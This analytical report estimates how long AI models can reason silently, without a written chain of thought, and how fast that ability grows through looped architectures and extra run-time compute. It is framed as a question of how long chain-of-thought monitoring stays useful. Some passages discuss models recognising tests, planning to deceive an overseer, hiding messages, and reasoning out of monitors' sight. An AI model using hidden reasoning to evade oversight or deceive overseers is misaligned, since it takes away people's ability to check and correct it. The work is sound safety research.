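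People have underestimated what models can do without written reasoning before. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and set two test questions for 2026. The easier one is to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one is to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

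### Measuring silent work in minutes

Hops are hard to compare with anything a person might do with an AI system. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* instead expressed a model's ability without written reasoning as a time horizon, based on how long easy mathematics problems would take a person. Opus 4.5, with its reasoning on, estimated how long each problem would take the median entrant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Without written reasoning, and with each problem repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those it had estimated at three to four minutes. Greenblatt called the reliance on a model's time estimates an important caveat.

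Ward and colleagues extended this approach in *Think Fast*, published in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and some safety-related skills, such as hiding messages in text. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

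To find out how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, the researchers used existing data where they had it, ran small trials for some benchmarks and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. They then fitted a curve for each model, relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time $t$. One way to write that curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as questions get longer. With $\beta = 1$, this is the formula from the invented example with models A and B.

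GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Across the whole series, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The interval is so wide because it accounts for variation across benchmarks, questions and runs, as well as errors in the human times. The researchers estimated it by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, drawing a new sample each time.

A second measure of difficulty uses the length of a model's reasoning instead of human times. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times with reasoning, and the length of its shortest successful chain of thought was taken as the question's difficulty. GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens without writing out its own reasoning, and that token count doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). The two methods roughly agree, which is some reassurance about the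 trend.

The level is less certain. In online discussion of the study, one reader noticed that Opus 4.7 seemed to do well on questions under a minute, badly on five-minute questions and well again on one-hour ones. Another found the likely reason, which is that all the questions above half an hour in the main analysis came from a single benchmark, in which a model reads a record of another AI agent's work and has to flag sabotage. A person needs a long time to read such a record, but a transformer takes it in all at once, so the task may require few serial steps.

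The researchers replied that their full set contains several other tasks longer than half an hour, and that including them hardly changes the trend. Leaving out any one benchmark doesn't change it much either. The critic accepted that the doubling time was fairly robust for this collection of tasks. But the study provides little evidence about hour-long tasks done without written reasoning, since it contains hardly any clean examples of them. Using only the questions with measured human times gives a doubling time of 349 days, but with a wide interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

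The three-minute estimate may also be too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so they may do it badly, and someone who tried harder to bring out this ability might get more from it. Ward and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound. They think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little to plan how to deceive an overseer over a long period.

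### The window for an hour of work

The nonprofit METR publishes the best-known estimates of AI models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete, when they are allowed to reason in writing. Its estimate for software tasks passed one hour in the spring of 2025, around the release of OpenAI's o3. The monitoring window for tasks of that length runs from then until a model can do them without writing its reasoning down.

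GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3 minutes without written reasoning in April 2026. An hour is 20 times as long, or $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ doublings. At 373 days per doubling, reaching it would take 4.4 years, until about September 2030. The ends of the confidence interval give 2.0 and 8.2 years. Counted from the spring of 2025, the window for one-hour tasks would last about five and a half years, but it might be anywhere from three to nine.

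The same trends also bear on new capabilities, where what matters is the ratio between a model's horizon with a chain of thought, $H$, and its horizon without one, $h$. Ward and colleagues compare their 373 days with METR's published doubling time of 182 days. Growth rates subtract, so

$$\frac{1}{182} - \frac{1}{373} \approx \frac{1}{355},$$

and the ratio doubles about every 355 days. A model's chance of silently doing a task at the limit of its own ability, $1/(1+H/h)$, would then roughly halve each year. On this evidence, written reasoning was becoming more important for new capabilities. The two trends had run together until GPT-4 and separated afterwards, as most further gains came from reasoning in text.

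The comparison is loose, however, because METR's tasks are pieces of software work in which an agent takes many actions, while the main *Think Fast* results come mostly from questions with very short answers. Programming also requires writing, which some models use to reason, for example in code comments. When *Think Fast* added tasks with many turns, in which the model could only issue commands, the newest models' horizons went up because they did well on some long jobs without a chain of thought. The difference in growth rates is more trustworthy than any figure for the ratio, because a constant mismatch between the two sets of tasks would cancel out.

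*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up to *Think Fast* by the same researchers, puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, using only mathematics problems, estimated 30 minutes. The median forecast in *Think Fast* had been about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. At the earlier pace, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years, but it took less than five months.

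The estimate is rough partly because the test has become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the follow-up, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4, and a curve fits poorly when a model fails almost no tasks. But the improvement seems to extend beyond a single benchmark. Astra did much better on the tasks that need steps in sequence, including chains of look-ups, visual puzzles and questions about causes. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, a less systematic test, likewise found it far ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on chains of facts.

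The table gives the time until a model can do one-hour and eight-hour tasks without writing down its reasoning, starting from each of the two models and assuming that the horizon doubles every 373 days. The ranges in the middle column come from uncertainty in the doubling time, and those in the right column come from uncertainty about Astra.

| Task length | From GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | From Astra (September 2026) |
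|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.4 years (2.0–8.2) | 0.6–2.0 years |
| 8 hours | 7.5 years (3.3–13.9) | 3.7–5.1 years |

With Astra as the starting point, the window for one-hour tasks closes between spring 2027 and autumn 2028, so it lasts 2 to 3.5 years rather than 5.5. If Astra's horizon is at the top of the researchers' range, the window had closed by the time Astra came out.

The ratio also stopped growing with Astra. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the silent horizon grew by a factor of 5 to 13, while METR's horizon grew by a factor of about 1.6 if it kept doubling every 182 days. The ratio would then have fallen by a factor of 3 to 8, reversing one and a half to three years of earlier growth. One model isn't enough to tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. A reader of the follow-up worried about silent horizons of a couple of hours within a year, which would take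 1.6 to 3 doublings. How likely that is depends on what caused the jump.

### Training new models on old models' reasoning

One way to help a model do the same work without written reasoning is to train it on an earlier model's written reasoning. Gwern describes how this might work in his reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. A model such as OpenAI's o1 works on a hard problem at length, following several dead ends before it reaches the right answer. The developer cuts out the dead ends and trains the next model on the clean version, to give it what Gwern calls "a more refined intuition". The next model needs less text for the same problem and can use its long runs for harder ones, which supply the next round of training data.

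His precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. Before each move, AlphaZero searched through many possible continuations and found better moves than its neural network would have picked immediately. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network made the next searches better, which in turn gave it better moves to learn from. By the end, according to Gwern, the network could play at about the level of a human professional in a single forward pass, without the search that this level of play had first required.

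If language models follow this course, the monitoring window for a task would begin to close as soon as someone collected enough successful chains of thought for it. A developer could do this deliberately, since long chains of thought cost money and users dislike waiting.

Researchers have trained models to do several steps of a chain of thought within one forward pass, but this doesn't make the pass any deeper, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Training can teach the model to use its layers better or to find a shortcut, as with the multiplication hints of Dhoot and colleagues, where the last two digits of each number were enough. It can't make the model do a calculation in one pass if that calculation needs more sequential steps than the network has. Go probably suits this kind of training unusually well, because a strong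 player can often recognize a good move from the pattern on the board. Parts of a cyberattack may be similar, such as recognizing a familiar type of flaw in code. Working out how an unfamiliar computer network will respond to a series of actions probably suits it less well.

The record up to April 2026 gives some evidence against a rapid effect. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, and developers had ample opportunity to train later models on their output. But silent horizons kept doubling only about once a year, half as fast as METR's horizons. Developers may have used the output mainly to teach models to write better chains of thought. Companies seldom publish what they train on, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's improvement came from training on reasoning models' output.

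### Reasoning in internal states

The limit on serial steps comes from the ordinary transformer's design, which developers can change. The most radical change feeds the last layer's list of numbers directly back into the first layer, without turning it into a word. Researchers at Meta tried this in 2024 with a method called Coconut. The model then goes through its layers as often as it would with a chain of thought, but without writing any reasoning that people could read.

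A looped transformer is a more moderate change. It sends each token through the same layers several times before producing the next token. If it repeats the whole stack $k$ times, the hidden depth is $k$ times as large. Reusing layers takes less memory than adding new ones.

The Redwood Research team (Sheffield and colleagues work at this AI safety organization) gives a rule of thumb for the depth of a standard transformer:

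$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 \text{list length}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 \text{text length}\rceil + 17\right).$$

A model with 64 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of $64 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}504$. Looping the whole stack four times raises this to about 22,000, which is more than any open model that reasons in text has today (the highest is under 17,000). A thousand steps of Coconut-style reasoning would raise it to about 5.5 million. The researchers expect the depth of standard models to grow by a factor of only about 1.22 a year if current training trends continue, doubling every three to four years.

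In late 2026, leading models still write their reasoning in words, but some have moved away from the standard design. The open Chinese model Kimi K3 uses a type of layer that gives it moderately more depth for its size. Google's experimental DiffusionGemma adds considerably more depth by revising a text in rounds and carrying hidden numbers from one round to the next. Google DeepMind researchers report that they can often decode those numbers, but the Redwood team doubts that such methods can replace a readable chain of thought.

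OpenAI's Astra was the case that worried people most. The Information reported that the model had a looped design, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited the model's use of the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka argues in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that loops add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a company would get the same effect by moving to a larger model.

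That is a fair point about loops, but it doesn't make the change small. Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, and OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than that. The Redwood team thinks Astra could have two or three times the depth of its predecessors. *Think Fast* found that a model's silent horizon doubles with about 1.3 times as many layers, according to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent…* (2026). If loops worked as well as layers, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about 6, and three times the depth by about 18. GPT-5.5's horizon of 3 minutes would then grow to between 19 and 55 minutes, which overlaps with the estimates for Astra.

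So greater depth could account for the whole jump. This is only a rough check, because the factor of 1.3 comes from open models that also differ in other ways, and the post's author expects loops to help less than new layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the Redwood team considers greater depth a plausible part of the reason. If greater depth does explain the jump, similar jumps may not follow every few months, since a developer would have to double or triple the depth again each time.

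It is unclear whether developers can do that. The published looped models listed in the same post include Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 32 loops in training; Ouro, which uses four loops; and the much larger Loopie, from July 2026, which uses two. In some experiments, performance got worse after a handful of loops. If this holds for the largest models, looping will give a limited, one-time gain, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

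The way a looped model stores its cache could matter more than the number of loops. Maarten Baert's *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth…* (2026) examines this problem. To save memory, a looped model may reuse cache slots. Suppose it runs ten loops per token but keeps only five slots, so that the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first loop then reads a result from the previous token's sixth. Information has moved from a later loop to an earlier one without passing through a word, so the reply to the objection about cached states no longer works. The hidden chain could grow with every token, even if the tokens were meaningless. Huginn's developers described this effect in their own paper.

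Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra shares its cache in this way. A commenter thought OpenAI's public statements would border on lies if it did. Baert gave Astra long random series of small calculations to do without a chain of thought, and it could handle about four times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model. After he changed the calculations to rule out statistical shortcuts, it could handle about three times as many. He doesn't take this as proof of a shared cache, and a deeper stack or better training might produce the same result.

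Huginn rarely ran 64 loops during training, yet it could use that many afterwards. The owner of such a model could raise the number of loops long after release, with no new training. An existing model might then show a new dangerous ability because somebody gave it more computation, as the original forecast says, but the extra reasoning would leave no text for anyone to monitor.

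## How far can more computation at run time replace a newer model?

Only someone who controls a looped model can raise its number of loops. With an ordinary model, people have to use extra computation in other ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, lists longer deliberation, multiple samples, search over partial solutions, and checking or reranking the results. People can also use tools and teams of agents. Any of these can raise an older model's success rate, but some stop helping long before others do.

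### Thinking for longer

The simplest way to use more computation at run time is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Ord estimates in the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a hundredfold increase in this computation often raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80% on a test that depends on reasoning. In some cases the score levels off well below 80%.

A model has to learn to use a longer chain of thought. Reasoning models learn this through reinforcement learning, which trains them with rewards. In one of Ord's examples, this training let a model benefit from chains of thought about 30 times as long as before, and the longer chains raised its score more than the training did at a fixed length. For the first reasoning models, the training added only about 1% to the total cost. An older model that rambles when told to think for longer may therefore become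 much more capable after some cheap further training, though it is then debatable whether it still counts as an existing model.

The first stretch of reasoning usually brings most of the gain. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly on four attempts each. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% on this measure with no reasoning and 45% at its high reasoning setting. Its low setting gave 78% of that improvement.

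On harder tests, more computation keeps raising scores for longer, but the gains eventually stop. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public test results by the number of tokens the models used. The paper came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, but doesn't necessarily reflect its views. For models from every half-year period in the data, scores stopped rising past some number of tokens. That number has generally grown over time, so newer models can benefit from longer reasoning than older ones can. This limits how far longer reasoning can bring an old model up to date.

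The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, sets another limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of about a million tokens. Past that point, a scaffold has to replace the earlier reasoning with a summary, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out. In a forum comment, Ord guesses that further reasoning then brings somewhat smaller gains. Most published curves stop before this length.

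### Trying again

A model can also start over. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

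If a model has a small probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, it needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A model with a tenth of a newer model's success rate therefore needs about ten times as many attempts, but it may still use less computation if it is small enough. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token, so *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) estimates the computation for $k$ attempts as $2Nk$ operations per token. If the attempts are equally long, a model with 10 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the computation that a model with 100 billion uses for one. If the small model succeeds 2% of the time and the large one 15%, those ten attempts give the small model an 18% chance of at least one success, which is better than the large model's chance with the same computation.

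An older model given ten attempts beats a newer one only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, one picked at random will be right 2% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

Extra attempts help less when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. If a model is right 1% of the time, the checker will accept 100 correct results and 495 wrong ones out of 10,000 attempts, so about 17% of the accepted results are correct. Another 10,000 attempts would not change that share. With an older model that is right 0.1% of the time, the same checker accepts 10 correct results and about 500 wrong ones, so only 2% of the accepted results are correct. An attacker trying out ways to break into a test copy of some software can tolerate this because each wrong result takes a few seconds to test,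 but somebody who needs weeks in a laboratory to test each one can't.

Without a checker, the scaffold can take a vote among the answers, which works when the correct answer is the most common one. On a question with two options, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches about 98% with a vote among 101 independent attempts, but one that is right 40% of the time falls to about 2%, because most of its attempts give the same wrong answer. A capability that has only just appeared will tend to produce only rare successes, which a vote would discard.

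Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates the benefit of making more of them. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna got 75% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on one attempt. If every question had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, it would have got more than 99% of them right at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues found that it did so for 85%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, went from 97.8% with one attempt to 97.9% with four, so nearly all of its mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded attempts.

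### Checking along the way

Starting over after every failure works poorly on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Only one in 1,024 full attempts will succeed, so the model will take about 10,000 steps on average to complete the task. If a program can check each step as soon as the model finishes it, the model can retry only the steps it gets wrong. It then needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 steps in all.

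Search methods are meant to get some of this advantage by extending the partial solutions that look most promising and dropping the others. AlphaZero did this with moves in Go and chess. A scaffold can do it for a computer program by running tests after each change, or for a mathematical proof by running a proof checker on each line.

Spending more computation on search at run time helps only as far as the system can judge unfinished work. Each line of a proof is either valid or not, though a valid line may lead nowhere. In a long intrusion into a computer network, getting a password is clearly progress, but an attacker may not find out for days that an earlier action set off an alarm. If the search drops a good plan early because it looked bad, extending the plans it kept won't recover the good one. And if the model never proposes a step that the task requires, more checking won't supply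 it.

### Tools and teams

Tools can supply things that more thinking would not. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), researchers let models look up passages from the same kind of data they were trained on. With the most relevant passages ranked first, Llama 3.1 8B did as well on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, as if Meta had trained it with 3.56 times the computation. Combining lookup, ranking and voting raised that figure to at least 11. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that some changes made after training improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training computation would, for less than 1% of the cost.

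Those are large gains for little money, but they are mostly one-time gains. Once a model has a search engine, a second one adds little. Developers also now release models with tools and scaffolds, so a newer model usually has them from the start.

A team of agents can use far more tokens than a single agent. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens with a team of agents as with a single one, and 15 times as many as a simple chat. Each agent has its own context window, so the team can read more material than would fit in one. But the agents have to exchange summaries, which lose information. Ord notes that a single agent has much the same loss when it summarizes its own earlier reasoning, so a team becomes more attractive once a single agent would fill its context window anyway.

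Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used a large team of agents to build a web browser from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin), the company's own account, describes the browser as a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and an OpenAI engineer quoted by Fortune (2026) credited the project's success to improvements in the models. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is plausible, because adding agents multiplies the errors they can't recognize along with the work they can do.

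Training also accounts for some of the gain from running models as teams. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which scored 78.4 on a test of finding obscure information online when it ran as a team, compared with 60.6 as a single agent. Its developer, Moonshot, had trained the coordinating agent for this job and left the others unchanged. An older model in an ordinary scaffold would probably gain less.

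### What ten times the training is worth

To compare an older model with a newer one, it helps to know how much more computation a user would need at run time to get the same performance from a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and let them search for different lengths of time before each move. Each tenfold increase in training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. Conversely, a program with a tenth of the training needs about 15 times the search to play equally well, and one with a hundredth needs about $15^2 = 225$ times.

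The exchange rate varies by method. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces estimates that Villalobos and Atkinson made in 2023, including how far each exchange can go:

- Tree search, as in board games, can replace up to 40 times the training at a cost of 40 times the run-time computation. The possible saving drops toward zero for a program that already plays almost perfectly.
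- Repeated attempts with expensive checking can replace 10 times the training, at a cost of about 28 times the run-time computation.
- Repeated attempts with cheap checking can replace up to 1,000 times the training, but at a cost of a million times the run-time computation.

Cheap checking therefore allows the exchange to go much further than anything else, at a rate of about 100 to 10.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped current language models by training computation and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. According to the post, a model trained with 10 times less computation needs about $10^{1.4} \approx 25$ times as much at run time. But the reported token counts are 1.6 million for the group with less training and 111,300 for the group with ten times more, which is a ratio of only about 14, or $10^{1.16}$. This difference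 is small next to the other uncertainties. For example, the training figures for most closed models are estimates, and the groups mix models from different companies and years.

The analysis counts tokens rather than computation, and a larger model uses more computation per token. If a developer divides ten times the training computation evenly between a larger model and more data, the model grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, and so does the computation per token. A 14-fold gap in tokens would then be about a 4.5-fold gap in computation. However, developers have been making models smaller relative to their training budgets, so the correct adjustment is probably less than a factor of 3.2.

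Ord's rule of thumb is that 100 times more training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more run-time computation. He credits this to both Jones and Epoch AI, although Jones's own rate gives 225 times. His earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, says that replacing a tenfold increase in training takes between 10 and 100 times more computation at run time. All the estimates are consistent with that range.

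| Estimate | Extra run-time cost to match 10 times the training | To match 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, from token counts | 14 times | about 210 times |
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 225 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | about 630 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, expensive checking | 28 times | out of range |
| Ord | about 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap checking | 100 times | 10,000 times |

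Where a source gives a rate for only one of the two columns, the other follows by squaring it or taking its square root.

Ord estimates that pre-training computation increased by a factor of 100 from each early GPT model to the next, including from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At a rate of 25 times as many tokens for each tenfold increase in training computation, an older model would need 1.6 million tokens to match a 64,000-token answer from a model with ten times its training computation, and about 40 million to match one from a model with 100 times its training computation. Both amounts are within the token budgets that the UK AI Security Institute has used in tests.

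Replacing a newer model with more run-time computation costs far more on tasks that are already expensive. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a newer model that needs 100 million tokens for a simulated network attack would cost $1,000 to run. An older model with a tenth of the training would need 2.5 billion tokens, costing $25,000. One with a hundredth of the training would need 63 billion tokens, costing about $630,000, if the exchange rate held that far.

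### Why equal gains cost more and more

Companies usually present the benefits of run-time computation on a chart where the score goes up in a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, points out that the horizontal axis of these charts is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost. A straight line then means that

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{cost}),$$

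and the cost of reaching a given score grows exponentially. If a hundredfold increase takes a model from 20% to 80%, each extra 10 points multiplies the cost by about 2.15. If 20% costs $1 per task, 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100. Going from 20% to 30% adds about $1.15, while going from 70% to 80% adds about $54.

Ord compares OpenAI's results with *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This brute-force approach also produced nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% of problems solved, so a straight line alone doesn't show that a model is using extra computation cleverly. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o1 did better than brute force, but says the company's charts provide little evidence for this. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be more impressive progress,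 because shifting the same curve to the left only reduces the computation needed for the same results.

The straight lines are consistent with the formula for repeated attempts, where doubling a small number of attempts nearly doubles the chance of success, because a test contains problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts, another in 1%, another in 0.1%, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts makes the model likely to solve roughly one more problem, so the total score rises by about the same amount each time.

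For a forecast about one dangerous task, the older model's chance of success on that task therefore matters more than the slope of the average. If the chance is one in a thousand, about 700 attempts will probably be enough, but if it is one in a billion, nobody will pay for the attempts, even though they would eventually succeed according to the formula.

### Where an older model stops improving

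In a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern argues that search at run time raises a score immediately, but the gains level off quickly and a smarter model is soon needed to make the search itself better. He gives the example of chess. Computers in the 1960s could easily search more positions per second than a grandmaster, but this didn't solve chess because the difficulty is finding the right positions to search.

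This matters most on long tasks. For example, if a model has to consider ten options at each step, a six-step task has a million possible paths and a twelve-step task has a trillion, because doubling the length squares the number of paths. A better model that can narrow each choice to three options faces only about 530,000 paths over twelve steps, so it can do the longer task with less search than the weaker model needs for the shorter one.

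Tests of language models suggest the same, although the evidence is thinner. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which was trained with about nine times as much computation. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, and Ruiloba Portilla suspects that the length of the tasks also matters. Each model's gain comes from only two reasoning settings, so the figure of 5.15 is not precise.

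*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result with a simplified mathematical model, in which a program produces several candidate answers and a scoring rule picks one. When the scoring rule is good and the task is easy enough, using extra computation to produce more candidates works better than using it for more training. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

A well-known 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues, part of the earlier optimism about small models, compared extra computation at run time with larger models. Gwern objects that it measured average performance with fixed models. He writes that it isn't surprising that many attempts by small, cheap models can beat a large model on easy problems. The hardest problems matter more to him because they are the most valuable, and other models can already do the easy ones. His objection seems even stronger for dangerous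 capabilities, since a new capability is by definition something that earlier models couldn't do in ordinary use. The rate of 25 for 10, measured at a score of 70% on short science questions, is therefore probably too favorable to older models on a long attack.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), goes further and argues that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of run-time computation, including many of the tasks in METR's tests. If so, the exchange rate for those tasks is infinite. But the reply accepts Ord's point that the training achieves this largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. It doesn't report how many of the tasks would have stayed out of reach given thousands of attempts and a reliable checker. Ruiloba Portilla's curves also leave out repeated attempts,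 so their leveling off mainly describes a model that thinks for longer within a single run.

Visual perception is a clearer limit on what longer reasoning can do. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score on the strictest metric fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Reasoning for longer won't usually correct such an error, because the model is reasoning from what it misread.

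An older model's poor vision probably matters little for attacks on software, where nearly everything is text. It could matter more for laboratory work, if a model has to judge a photograph of an experiment gone wrong. A lot of extra computation at run time would then help the older model little, while a newer model could have the ability at release. The older model might get around the problem by using a separate program to read the image, but only if one exists for that kind of image.

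### When the older model gets there first

A newer model usually has better training methods as well as more computation. Forethought's essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI that better methods reduce the training computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Suppose that a developer also uses four times as much computation each year. A model that is one year newer then has the equivalent of 12 times the training, and matching it at the rate of 25 for 10 costs

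$$12^{1.4} \approx 32$$

times as much at run time.

| Time between the models | Equivalent training advantage | Extra run-time cost for the older model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 12 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | 144 times | about 1,050 times |

The top row fits Ord's comparison of real models. OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same results on SWE-bench (a set of software tasks) and GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5 came out about four months after o3. One match doesn't confirm the whole table, and o3 already did well on these tests.

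When new models arrive every few months, an older model can match the next one on many tasks with little extra computation at run time. But it then has only those few months in which to show a new capability first. To show one a year or two before a newer model does, it would need tens or perhaps a thousand times as much computation, and it would be more likely to meet a step that it can't do at all.

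With more computation at run time, an older model is most likely to match a newer one on tasks that split into steps a program can easily check, such as finding a software flaw and showing that the exploit works. It is less likely to do so in a long operation where feedback comes late, and least likely in laboratory work, where checking is slow and much depends on perception.

Someone also has to want the result enough to pay more to get it early. According to the table, a task that costs $50 with next year's model would cost about $1,600 with this year's. A criminal group could afford that, and a government certainly could. But they would have to spend the money without knowing whether the older model was a few hundred attempts from success or would never succeed, since both look like a long series of failures. Anyone who can wait a year has good reason to, so the people most likely to run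 an existing model at great expense are those who can't wait or who want to know what the next model will be able to do.

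## Have past capabilities appeared first on existing models?

Some past capabilities appeared first on existing models, but in most of the well-documented cases a new model showed the capability first, usually on a large budget. This may be partly because developers, who can afford the most expensive runs, tend to do them on the model they are about to release, so older models often don't get a comparable test.

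For each case, it helps to ask what somebody first showed and when, whether the model was new, what budget and scaffold it had, and whether anybody had already given an earlier model a large budget. It also helps to distinguish the date of the first known success from the release date of the earliest model that could have succeeded. Somebody may later build a good enough scaffold and find that an old model had an ability all along. An attacker could have used that ability in the meantime, but nobody had any warning of it.

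### Visual puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an unreleased preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test.

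The larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, that is about $4,560, compared with $26 for the smaller run and about $5 for a person. Both runs averaged roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the larger run made more attempts, not longer ones. It used about 170 times as much computation to raise the score by 12 points, whereas the step from GPT-4o to six attempts by the o3 preview had raised it by 70.

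ARC Prize concluded that nobody could have got these results by running GPT-4 with more compute. But existing models had already scored far more than 5%. In June 2024, Greenblatt reached about 50% on the public puzzles by having GPT-4o, then about a month old, write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and testing them on the example grids. So an existing model with a heavy scaffold came first if the threshold is 50%, but a new model on a large budget came first if it is 85%, the score ARC Prize required for its grand prize. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

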